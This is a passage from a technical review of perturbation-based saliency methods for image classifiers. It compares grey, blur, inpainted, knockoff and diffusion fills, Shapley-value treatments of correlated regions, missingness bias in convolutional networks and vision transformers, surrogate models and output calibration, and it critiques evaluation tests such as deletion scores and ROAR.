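Noise lowers the accuracy further than the inpainter does, but that doesn't make it the better fill, because a patch of noise may also disturb how the network processes the surroundings. Even a perfect removal shouldn't bring the accuracy down to the 0.1% expected from guessing, since the habitat around the hole can be real evidence for a species. So the accuracy alone can't show which of the two fills is closer to a true removal. It does show that a blur leaves a lot of the evidence in place, which matters because Meaningful Perturbation and most of its successors use a blur.

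### Large gains and very small ones

The table gives the main results. The last row uses the whole image as the box for localisation and a random map for deletion.

| Method | Fill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet (low is good) | Deletion, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | Grey | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 |
| Sliding occlusion | Inpainter | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 |
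| LIME | Grey | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 |
| LIME | Inpainter | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 |
| MP2 | Blur | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2 | Inpainter | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| FIDO-CA | Inpainter | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |
| No real map | None | 39.7% | 0.2083 | 0.2151 |

The inpainted version does better in every pair, but by very different amounts. On localisation, the inpainter lowers MP2's error by 0.37 points, or about seven photographs in 2,000. Changing from Meaningful Perturbation to MP2, without the inpainter, lowers the error by almost five points. The inpainter lowers sliding occlusion's error by about three points, but the result is still close to that of a box around the whole image. The paper gives that baseline as 39.7% in one place and 38.56% in another, and inpainted sliding occlusion beats only the higher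 figure.

The deletion results are more convincing. The test replaces pixels with grey, which should favour methods that also used grey to make their maps, yet the inpainted versions of sliding occlusion and LIME still score better than the grey versions on both datasets. The largest gain is for sliding occlusion on Places365, where the grey version did worse than a random map.

In Agarwal and Nguyen's table, LIME with the inpainter has the lowest (best) deletion score on both datasets, with 0.1171 on ImageNet against 0.1311 for MP2 with the inpainter. Yet they write that MP2 with the inpainter outperformed all the other methods on deletion. On the saliency metric, which tests a tight crop, the inpainter helped sliding occlusion and MP2 but made no real difference to LIME. They suggest that LIME's superpixels are so coarse that it highlights mostly the same ones with or without the inpainter.

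### What the grey patches were doing

A photograph of a nail illustrates why the inpainted maps fit the object better. As a grey 53×53 patch slides towards the nail, the class probability starts to drop long before the patch reaches it, so the map shows a large blob around the nail. With the inpainter, the probability stays fairly steady until the patch covers part of the nail.

Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing a patch outside the object's box changed the probability by 0.09 on average when the fill was grey and by 0.04 when it came from the inpainter. Some of that difference may be context that the inpainter restored, so the grey patch's extra effect may not all be an artifact.

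LIME greys out parts of an image, and the classifier often labels the resulting patchwork a jigsaw puzzle or a maze. When those parts are inpainted instead, the predictions spread almost evenly over the classes. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the grey samples scored close to zero for "kuvasz" whichever parts were hidden, and the network labelled four of the five grey samples shown "paper towel". The inpainted samples mostly kept a high score but lost it when the dog's eye was missing. This variation let LIME's linear fit identify the eye, whichever random seed it used.

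### Are the maps more stable?

If LIME's maps change with the random seed because grey samples carry so little information, inpainted samples should make the maps more consistent. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images by changing one setting at a time and comparing the resulting maps in pairs, with a score of 1 for identical maps.

| Method | What changed | Structural similarity, usual fill | Structural similarity, inpainter | Rank correlation, usual fill | Rank correlation, inpainter |
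|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | Patch size | 0.698 | 0.781 | 0.404 | 0.317 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | Random seed | 0.553 | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | Random seed | 0.163 | 0.371 | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| MP2 | Mask size | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.698 |

LIME gains the most from the inpainter, particularly with 150 superpixels, where 500 samples have to cover far more combinations. The inpainter made sliding occlusion's pixel rankings less consistent, including on Places365, but Agarwal and Nguyen call the two versions of that method on par because the scores varied widely between images.

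How much inpainting helps LIME also depends on the picture. LIME's maps were steadier with inpainting for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but steadier with grey fill for most birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples where the inpainter did worse, the filled pictures kept a high class probability whatever was missing, so the linear fit had as little variation to work with as when every grey sample scores zero.

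Lindl and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and found the opposite for stability. They made ten LIME maps for each of 100 images with Inception-v3 and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.889 on its own, 0.723 with DeepFill, and 0.852 with the newer inpainter LaMa.

Their explanation is that plain LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour, whereas an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. But this was equally true in 2020, so it can't explain why the result reversed. A more likely reason is that Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its own mean colour, which is milder than the uniform grey in the earlier test. They also used a different classifier and measure of agreement.

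They measured the realism of the filled pictures with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal features on real and altered photographs and is lower for more realistic pictures. LaMa scored 6.7, the mean colours 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5, so DeepFill's fills were less realistic by this measure than flat patches of colour. The test used a reimplementation of DeepFill and had it fill many scattered superpixels at once, but the result still weakens the idea that DeepFill helped in 2020 because its pictures resembled real photographs in a network's features.

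Better fills improved the maps only slightly. Plain LIME averaged −1.625 on the saliency metric, where lower is better. DeepFill scored −1.637, and LaMa scored −1.766, or −1.816 when the mask extended three pixels beyond each superpixel. The largest gain, 0.19 on 100 images, is modest because the scores for the middle half of the images spanned more than one unit for every method. That gain also comes from the best of four mask widths. One map took about 4 seconds with plain LIME, 9 with DeepFill and 12 with LaMa.

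An inpainter can still identify important regions that flat colours miss in individual cases. In a photograph of a plaster on skin, LIME with LaMa ranked the plaster as the most important superpixel for the class "band-aid". Lindl and colleagues also tried eight ways of choosing a flat colour, including black and the average of the neighbouring superpixels, but none ranked the plaster first. They note that LIME works poorly when the replacement colour resembles the original content, or when the shape of the patch reveals what was there.

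### Should the inpainter fill the object or the background?

The inpainter replaces the object under the deletion objective and everything else under preservation. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because they considered deletion too easy to satisfy with artefacts. As evidence, they show example maps that FIDO made with each objective, and the deletion maps have more stray marks. The comparison is fair because only the objective changed, but they judged it by eye on a few photographs. They also thought that a generative model might fill background texture more easily.

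Agarwal and Nguyen think the opposite. DeepFill learned to fill a hole from its surroundings, but preservation requires it to invent a whole scene from the object in the middle. They tried both tasks on 50 bird photographs. The pictures looked realistic when the inpainter replaced the bird, but when it had only the bird to work from, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. This is also a judgement by eye, of the fills rather than the maps.

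Such a background could distort a preservation map. Suppose the mask keeps only a patch of breast feathers and the inpainter fills the rest of the picture with more feathers. The bird's score may rise because of the added feathers, but the map would mark only the small patch as important. Neither paper measured how often this happens. FIDO-CA's good result on the saliency metric suggests that this isn't the usual reason its maps are small, because that test crops the original photograph and uses no inpainter.

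Agarwal and Nguyen also take their results as confirmation that deletion is the better objective for an inpainter, because MP2 with the inpainter beats FIDO-CA on every accuracy measure. But the two methods differ in much more than their objective. MP2 removes cells one pair at a time on a 28×28 grid and stops at a set probability, while FIDO learns keep-probabilities on a 56×56 grid with a penalty on area.

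The other rows of their table don't support the conclusion either. MP2 with a plain blur already beats FIDO-CA on localisation and deletion, so its advantage doesn't depend on giving the inpainter an easier task. The original Meaningful Perturbation also uses deletion, yet it does slightly worse than FIDO-CA in all three columns.

The tests also favour one objective over the other. For the cat detector that needs only one ear, deletion marks both ears and preservation marks one. The larger mask will usually overlap better with a box around the whole animal, and removing both ears will lower the deletion curve faster, even though each mask is correct for its own objective. To settle the dispute, someone would have to run the same search with each objective, using the same inpainter on many images, and score the maps with tests that favour neither.

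### Healthy tissue as the fill

In medical imaging, the choice of fill matters more because a grey or blurred patch can itself look like disease. Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, define deletion as replacing suspicious tissue with a healthy equivalent. They train a variational autoencoder only on healthy images, so it should return a healthy-looking version of a scan that contains a lesion. A mask search in the style of Meaningful Perturbation then finds the region where swapping in the healthy version changes the diagnosis.

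Filling a region with healthy tissue differs from marginalising over it. A model trained on all kinds of scans might restore a lesion if the surrounding tissue suggested one, just as an inpainter often restores a bird's head, whereas a model of healthy tissue is meant to leave the lesion out every time. The resulting map therefore shows which regions would change the diagnosis if they were healthy. This is probably more useful to a doctor than knowing how the classifier would judge the scan without seeing those regions.

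Uzunova and colleagues tested the method on retinal scans with macular degeneration and on brain scans with lesions. They report that it outperformed other ways of perturbing the images and was more robust than methods such as Grad-CAM that use the network's learned weights directly.

*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (Major, Lenis and colleagues, 2020) applied the deletion objective to mammograms. Its inpainter was trained on 2,000 healthy scans and uses partial convolutions, which compute each value only from visible pixels and shrink the hole layer by layer.

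They first checked the inpainter's effect on the classifier with the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a scan with a mass gets a higher score than a healthy one. It was 0.89 on the original scans, 0.88 after inpainting parts of healthy tissue and 0.83 after inpainting masses. Filling in healthy tissue thus had little effect on the classifier's performance. But the classifier still usually scored diseased scans higher than healthy ones after the masses had been filled in. Either traces of the masses remained, or the classifier also uses other signs of disease.

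The finished maps covered about 2% of the breast and often followed the edge of a mass. On scans of 576×448 pixels, their centres were on average 137 pixels from the marked masses, compared with 144 to 200 pixels for CAM, depending on the threshold, and about 165 for plain gradients. The maps were much more compact than CAM's, but only slightly closer to the masses than CAM's were at its best threshold.

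Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, replaced the search with a trained masker. The inpainter fills the holes during training. Afterwards the masker needs only one pass, so it makes 75 mammography maps a second, while the search takes 27 seconds per map. The masker located 45% of the masses, compared with at most 28% for Grad-CAM and 30% for plain gradients. Lenis and colleagues counted a mass as found at an overlap of only 0.125, a quarter of the usual requirement, because they expected the classifier to focus on the edges.

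Neither mammography study compares the inpainter with a blurred or grey fill, because both groups consider such fills unsuitable for medical images. The gains over CAM and gradients could therefore come from the mask search as much as from the inpainted healthy tissue.

*VALD-MD*, a 2024 paper on medical diagnosis, discusses work that uses a healthy reconstruction differently. A diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, turns a scan into a healthy version, and the heat map is the difference between the two. This needs no mask search, but in the version that works without a classifier, the map shows where the scan looks abnormal and can't explain any particular classifier's decision.

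### Diffusion fills and their cost

Diffusion models can produce more convincing fills than DeepFill or LaMa, but they are slow. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, cite an estimate that Stable Diffusion takes five days to generate 50,000 samples on one A100 graphics card, or 8.6 seconds per fill. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 samples would take about 2.4 hours per image and RISE's 8,000 masks about 19 hours. They expect faster models to cut the time by orders of magnitude, but for now they recommend explanations made this way for checking a model or studying its failures, not for routine use.

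Their own study needs only a few fills per image because it replaces whole objects. It examines a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. A segmentation model outlines the detected seals, and Stable Diffusion fills the outlines with ice or water. In 36 of 44 images (81.8%), the detector then found no seals. Pasting the original seals onto new backgrounds, including offices and cities, suppressed the detections in only 42 of 660 pictures.

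Together these results are good evidence that the detector responds mainly to the seals rather than their surroundings. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues go further and conclude that it relies on the seals' shape, but removing a whole seal also removes its colour and texture. The method produces no saliency map, so it can't show which part of the seal matters. They suggest filling in only the head or neck as a next step.

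The fills can also fail. Stable Diffusion produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 edits meant to replace seals with boats. The detector still reported a seal in 10 of those 20, which suggests that it confuses some features of boats and seals. Some pairs of similar-looking replacements gave opposite results.

*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) also works with whole objects, for models that answer questions about pictures. A segmentation network proposes about seven objects per image, and Stable Diffusion 2 replaces them. The paper rejects blur because it can leave the meaning of a region intact, and flat colour because it adds something new that may confuse the model. Its own fills aren't neutral either, because they are chosen to make the correct answer false. Another model takes the masked picture, the question and the correct answer, and lists what should appear in the hole to do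 this. A changed answer therefore shows that the region can affect the response, but doesn't establish that the model relied on what was there before.

Other papers use diffusion fills after a map has been made. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) takes the most important region from a gradient-based map and redraws only that region until the classifier changes its prediction. The new content can show what the classifier responds to there, but the choice of region is no better than the map it came from. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, which uses Stable Diffusion to score maps, notes that the model can't reliably draw some of ImageNet's finer classes, so a fill may fail to produce the intended class even when the region is correct.

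## When does a plausible fill mislead, and what are the alternatives?

A good inpainter can hide the evidence that a saliency map is supposed to find. It tends to redraw anything the surroundings imply, such as the bird's head, so the map can show a region as unimportant even if the classifier relied on it.

For example, suppose half the pictures in a dataset show a polar bear on snow and the other half show a brown bear on grass. A classifier ignores the animal and returns 1 for "polar bear" if the ground is white and 0 if it is green. If a mask hides the snow, an inpainter trained on this dataset will paint it back in based on the white bear. The score stays at 1, so the measured drop is zero for the only region the classifier uses.

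A learned mask can be even more misleading. Under the preservation objective, the search can keep only the bear, because the inpainter will fill in the snow. If the bear covers less of the picture than the snow does, the area penalty favours this mask, and the map marks only the region that the classifier does not use.

The drop of zero is correct in that the snow adds nothing to what the bear already shows, but a user can't tell from it what the classifier relied on. Averaging over many masks, some of which hide the bear and the snow together, gives the snow some credit, but it gives the bear just as much.

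### Should a correlated region share the credit?

Much of the debate about this problem concerns Shapley values, another measure from game theory. To compute them, reveal the regions of a picture one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average over all possible orders. The score of a partly hidden picture depends on how the hidden region $R$ is filled:

$$\text{correlation kept:}\quad x_R' \sim p(x_R \mid x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{correlation broken:}\quad x_R' \sim p(x_R)$$

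The first option is marginalisation with a perfect inpainter. The second draws the contents of the region from a random picture, whatever the visible part shows, so a polar bear may end up on grass. For a picture of a polar bear on snow, the average scores are:

| Visible region | Correlation kept | Correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snow only | 1 | 1 |
| Bear only | 1 | 0.5 |
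| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the fill keeps the correlation between the bear and the snow, revealing the bear first raises the score by 0.5, and revealing it second adds nothing. The bear's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, and so is the snow's. If the fill breaks the correlation, the bear gets 0 and the snow gets 0.5.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for breaking the correlation. They distinguish the features of the world from the numbers a program receives. Bears and snow occur together in the world because both belong to the Arctic, but the inputs are the only causes of the program's output, and each input can be set without changing the others. To measure the effect of the bear's pixels, one should therefore hold them fixed and draw the other pixels from their usual distribution, independently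 of the bear. This doesn't require knowing why bears and snow occur together.

They also report experiments with linear models, in which breaking the correlation gave much smaller errors. However, they define a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its average value, which for a linear model is exactly the Shapley value with the correlation broken, so the experiments can't show which definition is better. A linear model also behaves predictably on unusual inputs, whereas an image classifier may not.

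Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* for keeping the correlation, partly for that reason. They generated data in which each example's 20 features were all roughly 0 or all roughly 1, except in a few outliers whose first five features took the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. With the correlation broken, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because combining half of an all-0 example with half of an all-1 example creates an outlier that wasn't in the data. The error rate was far lower with the correlation kept.

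Their second argument concerns models whose dependence on an input has been hidden. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it so that changing the entry for sex hardly affected its output. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Explanations that broke the correlation between sex and other entries gave sex no credit in the second network. When the correlation was kept, the two networks had similar explanations, because other entries still revealed the person's sex.

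The zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the network uses that entry, although Frye and colleagues consider it misleading. Someone looking for indirect discrimination needs the nonzero value that comes from keeping the correlation. But keeping the correlation has a serious drawback, because two models that agree on all realistic data always get the same explanation. In the bear dataset, a classifier that recognises bears and one that recognises snow would get identical maps, even though telling them apart is one of the main reasons to make a map.

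*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that whether to keep or break the correlation between features depends on the purpose. Breaking it was more useful for helping loan applicants change a model's decision. Keeping it recovered more of the relevant features in a biological dataset when the model used only a few of them. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) points out that preferring to be true to the model is a value judgement. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both options, because keeping the correlation requires modelling how the features are related, while breaking it produces out-of-distribution inputs.

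*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, crediting an ignored feature only if it contributes indirectly to the prediction. This requires knowing which features influence which others, which seems very hard to establish for the pixels of a photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks only that researchers state which version they computed.

Breaking the correlation seems a better way to find out what an image classifier relies on, provided the altered pictures still look realistic. A convincing picture of a polar bear on grass would expose a classifier that relies on snow to recognize polar bears. Pasting a random patch into a photograph rarely produces such a picture, and an inpainter trained on ordinary photographs tends to avoid unusual combinations.

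### The inpainter's habits and the knockoff fill

A third objection is that the map depends on the inpainter as well as the classifier. In the bird example, the score drops by 0.05 if the fill restores the head and by 0.65 if it doesn't. For the same classifier, an inpainter that restores the head 80% of the time gives an average drop of 0.17 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.65), while one that restores it half the time gives 0.35. Comparing several inpainters can reveal this dependence, but it can't show which map is right.

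In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) accept that generative fills reduce artefacts but argue that these fills cause over-regularisation, where the inpainter also predicts pixels that matter to the classifier, so the map omits them. They propose a fill that is realistic but differs as much as possible from the original.

They borrow it from a statistical method by Barber and Candès for deciding which variables help to predict an outcome. The method gives every variable an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, with two properties:

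- Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged.
- The knockoffs add no information about the outcome once the original variables are known. Constructing them without looking at the outcome guarantees this.

Within these limits, the knockoffs should be as weakly correlated with the originals as possible. For images, Popescu and colleagues approximate them with a variational autoencoder (VAE):

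1. Set one pixel to zero.
2. Pass the picture through the autoencoder and take that pixel's new value from the reconstruction.
3. Put the new value into the picture and move on to the next pixel, always starting from the latest version.
4. When every pixel has a new value, use the finished picture as the fill.

FIDO's search then learns which pixels to replace with those from this one knockoff picture. An ordinary inpainter fills each hole from the original pixels around it, but a knockoff has new values everywhere, so a knockoff of a handwritten 3 may look like an 8. The autoencoder doesn't guarantee this difference, though. When it compressed each picture into 16 numbers, it overfitted and gave poor knockoffs, so the experiments used five numbers instead.

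The knockoff fill was tested only on MNIST, using 2,966 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. On the saliency metric, where lower is better, the knockoff maps scored −0.391 and −0.398 for the paper's two objectives at a threshold of 0.5, while FIDO with an ordinary VAE inpainter scored −0.334 and −0.374. At a threshold of 0.4, the VAE was slightly ahead on the first objective, with −0.440 against −0.418.

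Knockoffs did better mainly for the digits 0, 3 and 8, and the VAE did better for most of the others. Popescu and colleagues suggest that knockoffs of these three digits usually look like another of the three, so the differences from the original lie inside the digit and the map stays compact. For other digits, the knockoff often has strokes further out, which enlarges the marked area. If they are right, the scores partly reflect what the generative model happened to generate, which is the third objection.

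Another test used a classifier trained to distinguish only 3s from 8s. For one of the two objectives, the knockoff maps marked the whole strokes that would turn one digit into the other, while the VAE maps often marked just a few pixels at the ends or curves. The method failed when the knockoff was a standard version of the same digit, and it produced more noise and artefacts for 5s and 6s.

Popescu and colleagues take this as evidence that generative fills miss important pixels. But a map with fewer pixels isn't necessarily missing any that the classifier used, and there was no independent record of which pixels it used. The knockoff maps seem useful for showing what separates two similar classes. It is unclear whether the method would work on photographs, where it is much harder to construct a realistic but very different counterpart for every pixel.

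### How masking biases a classifier

The other way to avoid a misleading fill is to use a classifier that can handle missing regions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how badly ordinary classifiers handle them. They use "missingness bias" to mean errors caused by how a region was removed rather than by the loss of its content.

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, here 16×16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, which also records the patch's position. The rest of the network works on a set of tokens and doesn't need a complete grid. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

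When half of each picture was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread fairly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the black patches themselves caused much of the change. By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. When ViT-S's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

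Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random noise caused a similar bias. Blurring them caused less, but the researchers could still roughly recognise the class of a completely blurred picture, so the blur had also removed less evidence. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones. The same pattern appeared in three other convolutional architectures and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images.

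Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. ViT-S was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when both received pictures with blacked-out regions, although dropping the tokens reduced its bias further.

The bias also affects saliency maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the most important patches between each pair of maps. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random ones. For ViT-S, they dropped tokens instead of filling them, so the colour had no effect and the maps agreed perfectly. That agreement isn't evidence that the maps are faithful.

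A more informative test removed the patches that a map ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, its own LIME maps did no better than maps from ViT-S or random maps. For ViT-S, removing the patches ranked highest by its own maps changed the predictions fastest. The black patches used in the test could have hidden real differences between the maps for ResNet-50, so its own maps may still have had some value.

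Masks learned in the style of Meaningful Perturbation also did no better than random maps on ResNet-50. That experiment used a black fill instead of the usual blur, so it doesn't show that the original method fails as badly. Dropping tokens wouldn't easily fix this method, because the search needs mask values between 0 and 1 and a token can only be present or absent.

### Is dropping tokens enough?

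*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias, and shows images that transformers still classify correctly but ResNet-50 does not. Jain and colleagues also concluded that transformers need no retraining, after finding that retraining with half of the patches removed at random greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but had little effect on ViT-S.

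Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found a limit to this. They removed patches by attention masking, which serves the same purpose as dropping tokens. In attention, each token gathers information from the others, and masking sets the weight of every missing token to zero. They then measured how far the transformer's class probabilities moved from those for the complete image.

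Most ways of removing patches worked well while fewer than a quarter of them were missing. Beyond that, the predictions shifted unless the transformer had been fine-tuned on incomplete images. After fine-tuning, attention masking and setting the patches to zero worked about equally well, so the training mattered more than the method of removal.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Jain and colleagues mostly checked the predicted class, which can stay the same while its probability changes a lot. Saliency methods usually depend on the probability. The studies also used different datasets and transformer sizes. But a picture with most of its tokens missing is unlike anything in ordinary training, even without grey or black patches. RISE hides about half of the picture, well beyond the range in which an untuned transformer was reliable.

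### Explaining a surrogate

Fine-tuning creates a second model, called a surrogate, that should give the same answers as the original but accept incomplete pictures. Covert, Kim and Lee train it by showing the original classifier $s$ a complete picture and the surrogate $g$ a masked one, and penalising the difference between their class probabilities:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,m}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( s(x) \,\|\, g(x_m) \big) \Big]$$

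Here $x_m$ contains only the visible patches, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The surrogate can't know what the hidden patches showed, so the best it can do is predict the average of the original's outputs over all the pictures that fit the visible ones:

$$g^*(x_m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, s(x') \mid x'_m = x_m \,\big]$$

Marginalisation estimates this same average, but the surrogate predicts it in one pass without generating any fills. Frye and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST by measuring the mean squared error between the predictions for incomplete digits and the original model's output for complete ones. The error was 0.0121 for a surrogate, 0.0257 for a generative fill and 0.0448 for pixels from random digits. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model runs for the same precision. However, each model needs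 its own surrogate, while one generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same data.

Covert, Kim and Lee then trained another transformer to predict the surrogate's Shapley values in a single pass. For bone and joint X-rays, the resulting maps had a deletion score of 0.307 (lower is better), compared with 0.573 for RISE and 0.847 for random maps. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the scores were 0.691, 0.860 and 0.951. These are large gains, but the tests used the fine-tuned surrogate to process the incomplete pictures, so they show that the maps describe the surrogate well, not necessarily the original classifier.

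In the bear dataset, the original classifier uses only the ground. When the ground is hidden, the surrogate still has to predict the original's output, so it learns to recognise white bears. A map of the surrogate may then mark the bear, although the original classifier ignores it. Surrogates avoid the need for an inpainter, but correlated regions remain a problem because even an ideal surrogate uses the correlation to make its predictions.

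Retraining a classifier on masked pictures has a similar drawback. Jain and colleagues warn that findings from the retrained model may not hold for the original, since the two were trained in substantially different ways. Retraining can also take a lot of computation. A full training run for ResNet-50 or ViT-S took them about 20 hours on four graphics cards.

The mismatch disappears if the deployed classifier was itself trained on masked pictures, because the explained model and the deployed one are then the same. Covert, Kim and Lee got similar results with a classifier trained this way. If such a classifier recognises polar bears when the snow is hidden, crediting the bear is also much easier to justify, since the deployed model can use it. But this doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing classifier.

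### Correcting only the outputs

An option that takes less computation is to leave the classifier unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a vision transformer correctly detects a tumour. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. Transformers can therefore also have a serious missingness bias when patches are blacked out.

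Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores $z$ for a masked picture and applies a linear correction:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The method fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for the masked picture matches the classifier's original prediction for the complete one. For example, suppose masking lowers the tumour score by 2 in every scan. A scan that scored 1.5 falls to −0.5, which counts as healthy, and adding 2 restores its original score. A healthy scan that falls from −3 to −5 returns to −3, so it remains healthy.

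Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how often the model predicted each class before and after masking. They ran tests on medical images, medical questions for a language model, and tables of patient data. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked best on the brain scans. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single one. When LIME used the corrected model on the brain scans, the regions it ranked most important also better preserved the original prediction on their own.

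A model can predict each class equally often and still be wrong about individual pictures, so a change in class frequencies is a limited measure. But the correction also kept or improved accuracy at every level of masking. It can't recover evidence that the classifier failed to extract from the visible patches, because it receives only the final scores.

MCal also needs far more data when there are many classes. Together, $W$ and $b$ contain six numbers for two classes and about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction this large may fit its training examples without working on new ones. They suggest adjusting each class score separately instead, which needs only 2,000 numbers, but they didn't test MCal on ImageNet.

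## How can one tell which refinement gives the truer map?

Without correct saliency maps to compare against, researchers usually test a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much the class score drops. But the removed pixels must be filled with something, and a map tends to do well when the test uses the same fill that produced it.

### Maps that win their own test

In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of an object a score of 0.9 and ignores a stretch of the background. Greying out the object lowers the score to 0.4, but greying out the background lowers it to 0.3, because the grey patch makes the picture look like a jigsaw puzzle. If an inpainter fills the regions instead, the score is 0.4 without the object and 0.85 without the background. Sliding occlusion therefore ranks the background first with grey and the object first with the inpainter.

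| Fill used for the map | Region ranked first | Score after greying it out | Score after inpainting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Background | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Inpainter | Object | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A lower score counts as better, so each test ranks the map made with its own fill higher. The inpainted map is the right one, but we know this only because the example uses a classifier that ignores the background.

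RISE has this advantage on one of its two scores. The deletion score, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, replaces pixels with the average colour, just as RISE's masks do. The insertion score starts from a blurred picture instead. This avoids false shapes such as the balloon, and Petsiuk and colleagues add that it gave every method a higher score. They didn't use blurring for deletion because they wanted "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and blurring small regions doesn't do that. But a fill that fools the classifier quickly may do so partly by disturbing the network, and the deletion score doesn't distinguish this from the loss of evidence.

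But a method can share its fill with the test and still score worse. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* tested RISE and Grad-CAM maps of a flamingo by removing one pixel at a time, starting with the most salient. Grad-CAM scored better when the fill was the average colour, which RISE itself uses, and RISE scored better when the fill was a blur. When the test kept the blur but removed the least salient pixels first, Grad-CAM scored better again. These results come from one photograph, but they show that the ranking can easily change with the fill and the order of removal.

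The same paper points out that these scores aren't normalised. A photograph's probability can fall less if it starts at 0.4 than if it starts at 0.9, so an average over many photographs gives more weight to those the classifier was sure about.

The problem is more obvious in FIDO-CA's removal test, which filled the gaps with FIDO-CA's own inpainter. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that FIDO also did better with the VAE or the local average than with an average colour, a blur or noise. The shared inpainter therefore can't explain the whole result. However, the VAE and the local average also build their fills from the visible surroundings, so the test may still favour fills of that kind.

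Their comparison with Meaningful Perturbation is weaker. They gave both methods the same area weight, although they estimated that Meaningful Perturbation needs about five times FIDO's weight to produce visually comparable maps.

A better safeguard is to score a method's maps using the rival method's fill. Agarwal and Nguyen scored maps made with inpainting by greying out pixels, and the inpainting versions of sliding occlusion and LIME still beat the grey versions.

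### What human boxes reward

Localisation error and the pointing game need no fill, so they avoid the circularity. But they measure agreement with a box that a person drew. A program that finds animals without running the classifier would therefore pass both, and a faithful map would fail both if the classifier recognised polar bears by the snow.

These tests are informative if there is independent evidence that the classifier relies on the object, as with the harbour seal detector. Without such evidence, a good result shows only that the map agrees with people, and a bad result may mean that the map is wrong, that the classifier relies on something else, or that the map marks only part of the object.

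### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which deals with the out-of-distribution problem directly:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the most salient pixels, say the top 10%, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
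4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, training several times at each level to average out chance differences.

The new classifier was trained on many blank patches, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to their unfamiliarity. A large fall means that the pixels the map highlighted contained information about the class.

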